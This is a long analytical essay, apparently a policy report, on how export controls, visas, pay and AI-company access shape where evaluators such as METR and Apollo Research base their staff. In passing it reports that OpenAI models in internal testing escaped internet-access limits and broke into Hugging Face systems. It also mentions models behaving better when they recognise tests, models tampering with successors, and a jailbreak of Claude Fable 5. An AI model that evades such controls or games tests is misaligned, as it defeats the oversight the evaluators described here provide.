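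Direct access to the weights probably is a release, and evaluators increasingly want it. Apollo Research (2026) renewed its founders' call for white-box access in May 2026. An evaluator that only sends prompts may have a good argument that it receives no export, but that argument is much weaker for one that studies the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, found that developers already restrict evaluators' access because they fear theft and leaks.

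### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive told US officials about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

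On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department can use these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department had sent them fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

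The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. The European Union also lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it only days earlier, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

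In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, including many of the largest American corporations, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic restored the model only to approved organizations, so a foreign engineer at a listed company could use it while an American at an unlisted one could not.

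Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. UK AISI soon had Mythos 5 as well, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) shows that it was running the model in its cybersecurity tests in July.

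### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick did not explain the order in his first letter, though he cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military intelligence services. The administration feared that those services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse powerful models. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 supports part of this concern. The company said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, so a serious jailbreak could have given the public those abilities.

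The order's breadth is harder to defend, because it covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies, while the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already asked Commerce about what looked like a significant new use of its powers in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

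Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. When it later tested the reported technique on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to all companies would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had a commercial interest, and the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, which suggests there was a problem to fix, even if a small one.

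A political motive is also possible, since the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and the two were fighting over the label in court. But hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month at the government's request. Whether the government's motive is security or politics, a dispute can reduce an evaluator's access even when it has nothing to do with the evaluator.

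### The September request about UK AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only a set of US organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to expand access.

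On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until the United States had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, so any such policy had not previously prevented it from testing before release.

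The security argument has some force, because a model that finds software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But while a delayed test can still find problems, it comes too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Earlier British and American government tests had led Anthropic to change its defences. Chatham House had warned in July that restricting non-American safety institutes would weaken the shared evidence needed in a crisis.

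This time a White House request was enough, without a formal export order. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it had no remedy of its own once the companies agreed. Its San Francisco office would not have helped, because the request applied to the whole institute.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. American companies could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If DeepMind's models were affected too, Washington had been able to restrict what a London-based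 company showed the British government, but the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted nearly six weeks. On 17 November, they wrote that access had been restored but that the institute could no longer take it for granted. No further interruption had become public by early December. Access still depended on the companies' goodwill and the White House's consent, and Britain had no new legal right to test models.

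### What happened to private evaluators

There is no public evidence that either event changed METR's or Apollo Research's work. RUSI, a London defence think tank, analysed the June order in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which treats access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity researchers as separate matters. The paper warns that unclear rules could leave evaluators without the access they need, but reports no instance of METR or Apollo losing access to a model because of the order.

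Evaluators probably still faced some disruption in June. Anthropic disabled the models for all users, so an evaluator studying Fable 5 through an ordinary account would have had to stop. Several private organizations, which Anthropic did not name, had finished testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is also not public whether any evaluator was among the organizations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

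The September request reportedly concerned only UK AISI. METR's access to Anthropic grew soon afterwards, when six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices. Apollo's position is less clear because Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organizations, and Apollo is an American company with most of its staff in Europe.

### The same order applied to three teams

Suppose three private evaluators are testing a new model through their own accounts when the government issues an order worded like the one of 12 June. The first is in London and employs mostly British citizens, along with an Indian researcher on a temporary visa and one American. The second is in Berkeley and employs US citizens, green-card holders and foreigners on work visas. The third is also in Berkeley and employs only US citizens.

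The London team would need a licence for everyone. Its British and Indian members are foreign persons, and because the order also covers exports to any destination, even the American probably could not use the model from London. The order would no longer apply to the American in California, but a British colleague there would still need a licence. If the US government then exempted Britain, the British staff could return to work, but the Indian researcher might still need a licence, because sharing controlled technology with someone from a third country can count as a reexport.

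In the mixed Berkeley team, citizens and green-card holders could continue while their colleagues on visas could not. Separating the two groups would be difficult, and Greenberg Traurig warned that controls might have to cover shared internal tools and automated agents that send requests to a restricted model, as well as direct logins. If the only person at a small evaluator who understood a particular test were on a visa, the test would stop. A lead researcher on a visa might be unable to look at the model whose results they were supposed to check. METR, which sponsors visas for foreign recruits, comes closest to this case.

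The all-American team would need no licence. It would still lose access to the model if the company shut everyone out, as Anthropic did, but it would be the easiest to readmit because the company would only have to check a few passports. The order of readmission could change again if the government made a list of approved organizations.

| Team | Under an order like that of 12 June | If the company cannot check nationality | If the government approves a list, as on 26 June |
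|---|---|---|---|
| London | Licence needed for everyone in the office | Whole team loses access | Probably excluded, as the first approved organizations were American |
| Berkeley, mixed | Licence needed only for staff on visas | Whole team loses access | Whole team readmitted if its employer is listed |
| Berkeley, all American | No licence needed | Whole team loses access | Readmitted if listed; otherwise waits for the company |

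Apollo does not fit neatly into any row. As an American company, it could be on a list of US organizations, and the 26 June letter covered listed organizations' foreign employees. It is unclear whether that would include London staff employed through an English subsidiary. An evaluator with only an English company would have a weaker claim to be listed.

The location that best protects an evaluator legally may not give it the best access to models. An English organization with no American parent is largely out of reach of the IRS and congressional subpoenas, but it and most of its staff are foreign persons under US export law. A hostile administration could stop it from testing American models without touching its bank account or offices. That risk matters much less to a policy institute such as GovAI.

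Staying in the US reduces this danger but does not remove it. Export law gives the government little power over an all-American team working in the country. However, the September request had no visible basis in export law, and an administration could just as informally ask AI companies to exclude an American evaluator. The companies could refuse, but they would have to weigh one evaluator's access against their own relations with the government.

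## Staff, salaries and visas

An evaluator has to hire a foreign researcher before export rules can affect what that researcher may test. Recruits live in a few places, they have partners and children, and many need a visa. A small organization can end up in London or Berkeley for these reasons, without considering the risk of a hostile government.

### Shared offices and training programmes

A researcher who moves to a city with one suitable employer may have to move again when a grant runs out. The move is less risky if several suitable employers are in the same city, or even the same building. A new organization there can also hire people who already live nearby.

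The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), the city's shared office, opened in September 2023 with Apollo Research among its early members. In an appeal to donors, LISA argued that many London researchers and engineers wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to the San Francisco Bay Area, because of "visas, partners, family, culture, etc." It also pointed out that the major AI companies had London offices and that British officials were half an hour away. LISA did not mention protection from a hostile American government, though it had every reason to list London's advantages to donors.

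Sharing an office is also cheap. LISA put the cost of a basic office for 120 researchers at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 each. People who worked there went on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, so the office benefited larger employers as well as its own members.

MATS does the same on a larger scale. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, and three-quarters of its alumni work in the field. METR, Apollo and UK AISI have hired alumni. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in the winter of 2022–23 and wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". The programme let the founders get to know and trust each other before committing to anything.

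Apollo Research gave no reason for choosing London when it launched, though it mentioned that many of its first staff had already worked together. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* reports that Hobbhahn grew up in Nuremberg and moved to Britain to work on AI safety. So he went to where the field was rather than starting an organization at home. When Prospect's reporter met him in 2023, Apollo shared a co-working space in Whitechapel with other safety teams. In autumn 2025 its office was still in the same building as LISA's.

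### Why MATS has a London office

MATS started in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy later paid for a London extension for one of the Berkeley cohorts, giving researchers extra months to finish projects they had begun in the main programme. The AI company Conjecture provided the office space.

MATS gave its fullest reasons for choosing London in a review of the extension that ran from April to July 2024. London was the largest AI safety hub outside the Bay Area, and some mentors worked in nearby time zones. Foreigners could also get a visa for up to six months of independent research in Britain, while American rules typically limited them to visits of three months. The main programme lasts about three months, so foreign researchers who completed it in Berkeley might then have to leave the country. Of the 36 researchers in the extension, about 16 worked at LISA, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely.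 Those who worked remotely mostly cited visas and personal reasons.

All of this happened under President Biden, before Senator Cruz wrote his letter about GovAI. Safety researchers were therefore already moving to London because of American immigration law before Trump returned to office.

MATS planned for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, most of them in Berkeley. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows usually choose London because their mentor works there or because they prefer to live in Britain. MATS also offers London to fellows who have trouble getting an American visa. But it provides J-1 exchange-visitor visas for Berkeley and no visa support for London, so this option works only for fellows who can enter Britain without MATS's help. If MATS seriously expected the United States to shut out its fellows, it would probably have arranged a better fallback.

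By July 2026 MATS had its own London office, on Central Street, and was seeking an office manager with experience of managing a growing space (*Office Manager (London)*, 2026). Like MATS's English company, the office could be a hedge against political risk or ordinary growth.

There seems to be no published survey of where AI safety researchers in general want to live. The closest is a questionnaire that MATS gave its 2024 extension group, which drew 16 responses. Between 30% and 50% of respondents, or roughly five to eight people, raised concerns about visas or geography, such as the shortage of jobs outside the Bay Area and the difficulty of getting permission to work in the United States. More of them worried about lacking the experience that employers want. Most respondents had been working in London, and the question was about their careers rather than their preferred city. This is thin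 evidence, but it suggests that some people in London would have moved to California if they could. However, several researchers already in the United States chose to work remotely rather than move to Berkeley.

### What a researcher costs in each city

METR advertised a higher salary in Berkeley than Apollo Research did in London, but for a more experienced hire, so the gap may not be due to location alone. METR's *Senior Software Engineer* (2025) listed $240,558 to $318,138 for someone with at least seven years' professional experience. Apollo's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, from autumn 2025, listed £100,000 to £200,000, which Apollo converted to about $135,000 to $270,000, and required no industry experience. The middle of METR's range was 38% higher than the middle of Apollo's.

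A single Apollo job advertised in both cities gives a fairer comparison. In September 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed it at $204,000 to $385,000 in San Francisco and £136,000 to £258,000 in London. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate Apollo used in 2025, the advertised salary was about 11% higher in San Francisco. In August, the gap was about 10% for another job, Apollo Research's *AI Security Researcher*. Most of the difference between METR and Apollo in 2025 therefore probably came from the employers and the jobs, not the cities.

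Payroll taxes shrink the gap further. British employers pay National Insurance at 15% on nearly all of a salary, with no upper limit. American employers pay 1.45% for Medicare and 6.2% for Social Security, but the Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of salary in 2026. The table adds these taxes to the midpoint of each advertised salary range.

| Job and date | City | Advertised salary | Middle of range | With employer's payroll tax |
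|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, senior software engineer, 2025 | Berkeley | $240,558–$318,138 | $279,000 | $294,000 |
| Apollo, evaluations researcher, autumn 2025 | London | £100,000–£200,000 | $203,000 | $232,000 |
| METR, member of technical staff, March 2026 | Berkeley | $285,548–$503,116 | $394,000 | $411,000 |
| Apollo, security and control researcher, September 2026 | San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 | $295,000 | $310,000 |
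| The same Apollo job | London | £136,000–£258,000 | $266,000 | $305,000 |

On these figures Apollo would save only about $5,000 a year by hiring in London. At an exchange rate of $1.27 to the pound, which LISA used in its appeal, the saving would be about $23,000. The table also leaves out health insurance, which usually costs American employers more, as well as pensions, shares and rent. Even so, lower labour costs are a weak explanation for keeping Apollo's staff in London.

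METR's pay has risen quickly. By August 2026, its job posting *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offered $328,000 to $579,000 for work in Berkeley. METR's *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies, which are the obvious alternative for its recruits. METR could presumably hire many good engineers for less in London, so its willingness to pay Bay Area salaries suggests that it places a high value on being there.

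### American work visas and the $100,000 fee

The usual American visa for a skilled foreign employee is the H-1B, which an employer requests and which lasts up to three years at first. The government issues 65,000 a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Employers want many more than that, so the government uses a lottery to decide which requests to consider, and an evaluator can lose its chosen candidate in the draw.

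Universities and nonprofit or government research organizations are exempt from the H-1B cap and can apply at any time. In its 2026 advertisements, METR told foreign candidates that it could "likely sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa". In a 2023 listing, it had said more confidently that it could skip the lottery because it was a nonprofit. The newer wording is safer because 501(c)(3) status is not enough, and research must also be a fundamental part of the organization's work. A charity that mainly campaigned for AI laws would probably have to enter the lottery.

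Apollo gave up any claim to this exemption when it became a company in January 2026, months before it opened its San Francisco office. Researchers with an exceptional record can still apply for an O-1 visa, which has no cap. Someone who has worked for Apollo's English company for a year may be able to transfer on an L-1 visa if the two companies have common ownership and the person is a manager or has specialized knowledge. Apollo has offered internal transfers to San Francisco. A London office can therefore help an organization move staff to the United States, as well as giving it a place to employ them outside the country.

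On 19 September 2025, Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker from abroad. The order had no general exception for research nonprofits, so METR would have had to pay the fee for a recruit in London or Toronto even if it could avoid the visa lottery. Trump said the fee would protect American workers from cheaper foreign competition, according to *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas* (Wiseman, 2026). Critics of the H-1B programme have long accused technology companies of using it to replace Americans, a complaint that has little to do with AI safety.

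Judges disagreed about whether the fee was legal. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled against it in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Sorokin found that the administration needed approval from Congress. On 24 July, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed, according to Raymond's (2026) *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*.

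On 25 August the administration instead proposed a regulation that would charge $103,265, but only for H-1B requests that count towards the annual cap. Nonprofit research organizations would keep their existing fees, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year* (Jacob, 2026) reports that Trump extended the original order in September. The extension left Sorokin's ruling in place, so in late September the government could not collect the original fee, and the replacement was still a proposal. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) describes further restrictions that month on hiring skilled foreigners, so employers had little reason to think the rules were settled.

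Spread over a three-year visa, the proposed fee would cost Apollo about $34,000 a year, several times the $5,000 the company would save on pay and payroll tax by hiring in London. METR would probably owe nothing, so the charity could hire more easily than the company with investors, the opposite of what people usually assume.

### British work visas

Britain does not allocate skilled worker visas by lottery. An employer with a sponsor licence can hire a foreigner for an eligible job that meets the salary threshold. The general threshold was £41,700 from July 2025, less than half of Apollo Research's lowest London salary offer that autumn. Scientists and engineers with a strong record can instead apply for a Global Talent visa, which does not tie them to one employer. Tech Nation, which assesses technology applicants for that visa, runs a job board that has listed a job at Apollo as *Research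 Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*.

In 2026, Apollo Research opened every role to candidates in either London or San Francisco. It sponsors visas in both the UK and the US and pays the visa fees, though it does not promise sponsorship for every job. A recruit who cannot get into one country may still be able to work in the other. METR cannot offer this option because its only office is in Berkeley.

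| Rule | METR | Apollo Research | GovAI and MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B cap and lottery | Probably exempt | Applies | GovAI may be exempt as a research nonprofit; MATS uses J-1 visas for fellows |
| $100,000 fee of 2025, blocked in court | Would apply to recruits abroad | Would apply to recruits abroad | Would apply to H-1B recruits abroad, but not to J-1 fellows |
| Proposed $103,265 fee | Probably exempt | Would apply to requests under the cap | Depends on the same research exemption |
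| British sponsor licence | No British office | English employer needs one to sponsor staff | English employers need one to sponsor staff; MATS gives London fellows no visa support |

### Two moves to the Bay Area

The AI Security Institute opened its San Francisco office partly to "hire more top talent". Many of the people it wanted already lived there, and Britain's easier visas are little help in recruiting people who do not want to leave California.

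Geoffrey Irving, who had left Google DeepMind to become a research director at the institute and later its chief scientist, made the same move in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote about returning to the Bay Area "for family reasons" and starting a nonprofit there to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Family was probably Irving's real reason for leaving, not a polite excuse. Irving called the institute a favourite job, planned to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for the vacancy. Irving also thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased. A new safety organization will therefore probably start in the Bay Area because its founder's family life is there, whatever the American government thinks of AI safety.

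### When a hiring problem is a political risk

If political risk includes any government action that damages an organization's work, it clearly includes the $100,000 visa fee, and an evaluator that hires in London to avoid the fee is responding to political risk. But the evaluator is also trying to recruit staff, so under this definition talent and politics are no longer competing explanations, and almost any foreign office would count as evidence for both.

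A narrower and more useful question is whether the organization's leaders feared that a government would act against them or groups like them, or whether they faced a hiring problem that any similar employer would face. One test is to imagine that the government had granted the visa and refunded the fee. If the organization would then have put the employee in Berkeley, it created the London job to solve a hiring problem. If its leaders would still have wanted some staff, records or money outside the United States, they were worried about something other than hiring.

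By this test, most cases here are about hiring. MATS used London in 2024 because its researchers could stay there longer and because colleagues and mentors were nearby. LISA wanted to employ people who were not going to move to California. UK AISI went to San Francisco to recruit, and Irving returned home. Apollo gave no reason for choosing London in 2023, so its case is harder to classify, but its founders' existing ties are enough to explain the choice.

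MATS's offer to place fellows without American visas in London falls in between. The second office is a hedge, since it limits the damage if a visa application fails. But consulates refused visas long before Trump, and a refusal may have nothing to do with a fellow's research. It would be different if officials began refusing visas to METR's recruits because of METR's reports, or extended to evaluators the visa bans they had imposed on the leaders of anti-disinformation groups. A job in London would then protect the employee from a hostile act, even though the paperwork would be the same.

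The test depends on knowing what leaders were thinking, and they have reasons to be discreet. An evaluator that publicly blamed the US government for a move might attract the attention it feared, while "access to talent" is a safe reason to give. An organization's actions are a useful check on such statements. Trouble getting visas for foreign staff does not explain why it would move American citizens abroad, transfer its reserves to a foreign bank or give up its American legal seat, so any of those steps would be much better evidence of political fear than another job advertisement in London.

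## Closeness to AI companies and to funders

Besides a good team, an evaluator needs models to test and funding. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to give it access to unreleased models, have their headquarters in San Francisco, and most of its potential donors are American. But an evaluator can get both access and funding from abroad. Apollo Research spent its first years in London testing American models with American grants, so an evaluator would need a reason beyond model access to open an office in California.

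### What remote testing misses

Most outside tests have needed no travel. An AI company gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and the evaluator sends it prompts over the internet, which someone in London can do about as well as someone in Berkeley. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers secure access to early checkpoints.

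By September 2026 Apollo Research thought such tests were no longer enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and an outsider who sees only the model cannot check those. Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

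An incident in 2026 supports the argument about timing. During OpenAI's internal testing, its models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent this. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't change when the break-in happened.

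### Why embedded evaluators work on site

Charnock, Williams and colleagues made the fullest case for embedded evaluation in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They want outside evaluators to have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work, and compare the arrangement to inspections of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

The first trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. That summer METR and Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were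 often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, as some employees do. They prefer on-site work because evaluators learn more about how the company works, can talk to its staff more easily, and can use sensitive systems under stronger security. Security is the hardest of these to match from London, because a company can put a visitor at a supervised computer and control what leaves the building, but has much less control over a room on another continent. The time difference also makes remote work harder, since 9 a.m. in San Francisco is normally 5 p.m. in London.

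Being on site also has drawbacks. Visitors may see trade secrets by accident, so companies may vet them and restrict where they can work afterwards. A small evaluator could find it hard to spare staff under those conditions.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised them "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over the companies' decisions.

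### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

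The six probably work in OpenAI's offices, since OpenAI lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a parallel six-week project in which Transluce staff work on site, with desks and devices provided by OpenAI. San Francisco is the most likely city for Apollo's team, although OpenAI also has an office in London.

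If the work is in San Francisco, its length favours an evaluator with staff already there. Visa-free visits are too short and do not generally allow employment, so Apollo could not send six Europeans for four months without work visas. Otherwise, it would need people in California who did not require a visa. OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Under an export order like the one of June 2026, a company might have to reject a foreign evaluator during this approval process.

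Assessors working inside OpenAI's building have far less access than employees do. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

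Apollo also finds it hard to publish what its team hears in conversation. Apollo said it needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or its own independent proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise. By 4 December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

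These terms weaken two of the reasons for being on site, since Apollo's team can't talk freely to employees or follow their discussions. The remaining security benefit goes mainly to OpenAI. Still, the agreement gives Apollo training records and unreleased models that it would be unlikely to get in London. An evaluator that wants such work needs people who can spend months at an AI company's offices, but its headquarters can be elsewhere.

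### Apollo's San Francisco office

Apollo Research had three people in its new San Francisco office in May 2026 and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. The office is near Salesforce Park, in the city's business district. Apollo was hiring for its scheming research team and its monitoring team in London and San Francisco.

In a hiring round with a deadline of 3 January 2026, Apollo Research listed London as the place of work for research scientists, evaluation engineers and software engineers. By September, all its roles were open in either city.

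Apollo explained in May that it was opening an office in Washington because of interest from the US government, but gave no such explanation for its San Francisco office. Altman's promise came four months later, so it cannot have been the reason. METR's pilot at Anthropic had already shown in March that embedded work was possible, so Apollo may have expected more of it. The San Francisco office also made sense without embedded work, because Apollo had become a company with a product to sell and the city has many of the likely customers, investors and recruits.

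Putting ten people in the United States made more of Apollo's staff subject to American courts and visa rules, so the move did not protect the company from American politics, whatever the reason for it. A company worried mainly about the US government would hardly have made that choice.

Other evaluators are recruiting nearby. In September 2026, the Effective Altruism jobs board listed a technical post in "embedded assessments" in Berkeley. METR can send people from Berkeley across the bay to Anthropic or OpenAI without anyone having to move.

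### AI companies in London

London evaluators might not need to move to be close to AI companies, because the companies are expanding there. Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic had taken space for 800 people in London, about four times the number it then employed there. OpenAI had opened its first permanent British office, and Google was moving teams into a new building in King's Cross. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times as much as in all of 2025.

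This is good evidence that evaluators can get to know people at AI companies without moving to California. An Apollo researcher in London can meet local staff from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If these companies let evaluators use secure rooms in their London offices, evaluators could do embedded work there too, and British staff would not need American visas.

But an office with 800 desks doesn't necessarily have 800 employees, and an evaluator has to be near the right ones. To check how a company monitors its agents, an evaluator needs the people who run the monitors, who may be in San Francisco even if hundreds of their colleagues are in London. A London office also doesn't put a company's models under British control. The June 2026 directive restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models wherever they were, so being near Anthropic's London office would not have given an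 evaluator a better claim to use them.

The expansion also makes it harder for London evaluators to hire. A property developer quoted by Constantin said the move to London is "all about talent", and British startups are already struggling to compete for staff. Safety researchers who could not or would not leave Britain now have more employers to choose from. Being near the AI companies may make meetings easier, but evaluators may also have to pay higher salaries.

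### Could an AI company leave the United States?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that these companies could not leave even if they badly wanted to, because the president could stop them without asking Congress. If so, an evaluator that left America could not expect them to follow eventually.

To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and models. Taking advanced chips out of the country counts as an export, so the government could refuse permission. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners during a declared emergency. Redwood Research thinks trying to move the chips secretly would be hopeless, because smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time and a leading AI company would need to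 move millions. A company that abandoned its chips and started again abroad would lose its models and American investors, and could not easily buy replacement chips, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software.

The June 2026 order is evidence that the government would act. Lawyers can dispute whether a prompt involves an export, but a company that copied a model's weights to servers in another country would have a much weaker argument that it had not exported anything.

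The emergency powers are less certain. The law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to use it against TikTok partly for that reason. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a model's weights as informational materials. Courts have also rejected Trump's use of the law for tariffs, though Redwood Research replies that a ban on transactions, unlike a tariff, is not a tax. Even if the AI company won its case, it might not survive having its bank accounts frozen for months before the ruling.

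The essay also assumes that leading companies do most of their computing in the United States. The author did not find good estimates for every company, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the data centres, have nearly all of their AI centres there. The assumption is therefore reasonable for now, but could become less so if the companies build heavily in the Gulf or Europe.

The weakest claim is that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash. Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing in London without any visible attempt by the US government to stop them, though both have kept their headquarters in America and nobody has suggested that they are trying to escape. The argument is convincing for a sudden and complete move, although no leading AI company has tried to leave.

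None of these obstacles would stop an evaluator from moving. Apollo has a few dozen employees and no data centre, and it could close its San Francisco office without national consequences. An evaluator abroad could still study models whose weights anyone can download, and perhaps work with Google DeepMind, though DeepMind's parent is American. But to study unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would need permission from companies that the US government can prevent from leaving. Those companies would also struggle to defend it, because OpenAI, for example, could not credibly threaten to move to London if the White House asked it to drop an evaluator.

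### How American grants reach London

Evaluators do not need to be near their donors. Apollo was a London team in June 2023, when Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) recorded its startup grant. Open Philanthropy later added general support, which an organization can usually spend as it sees fit. The two grants totaled about $3.7 million, and the donor did not require Apollo to move to America.

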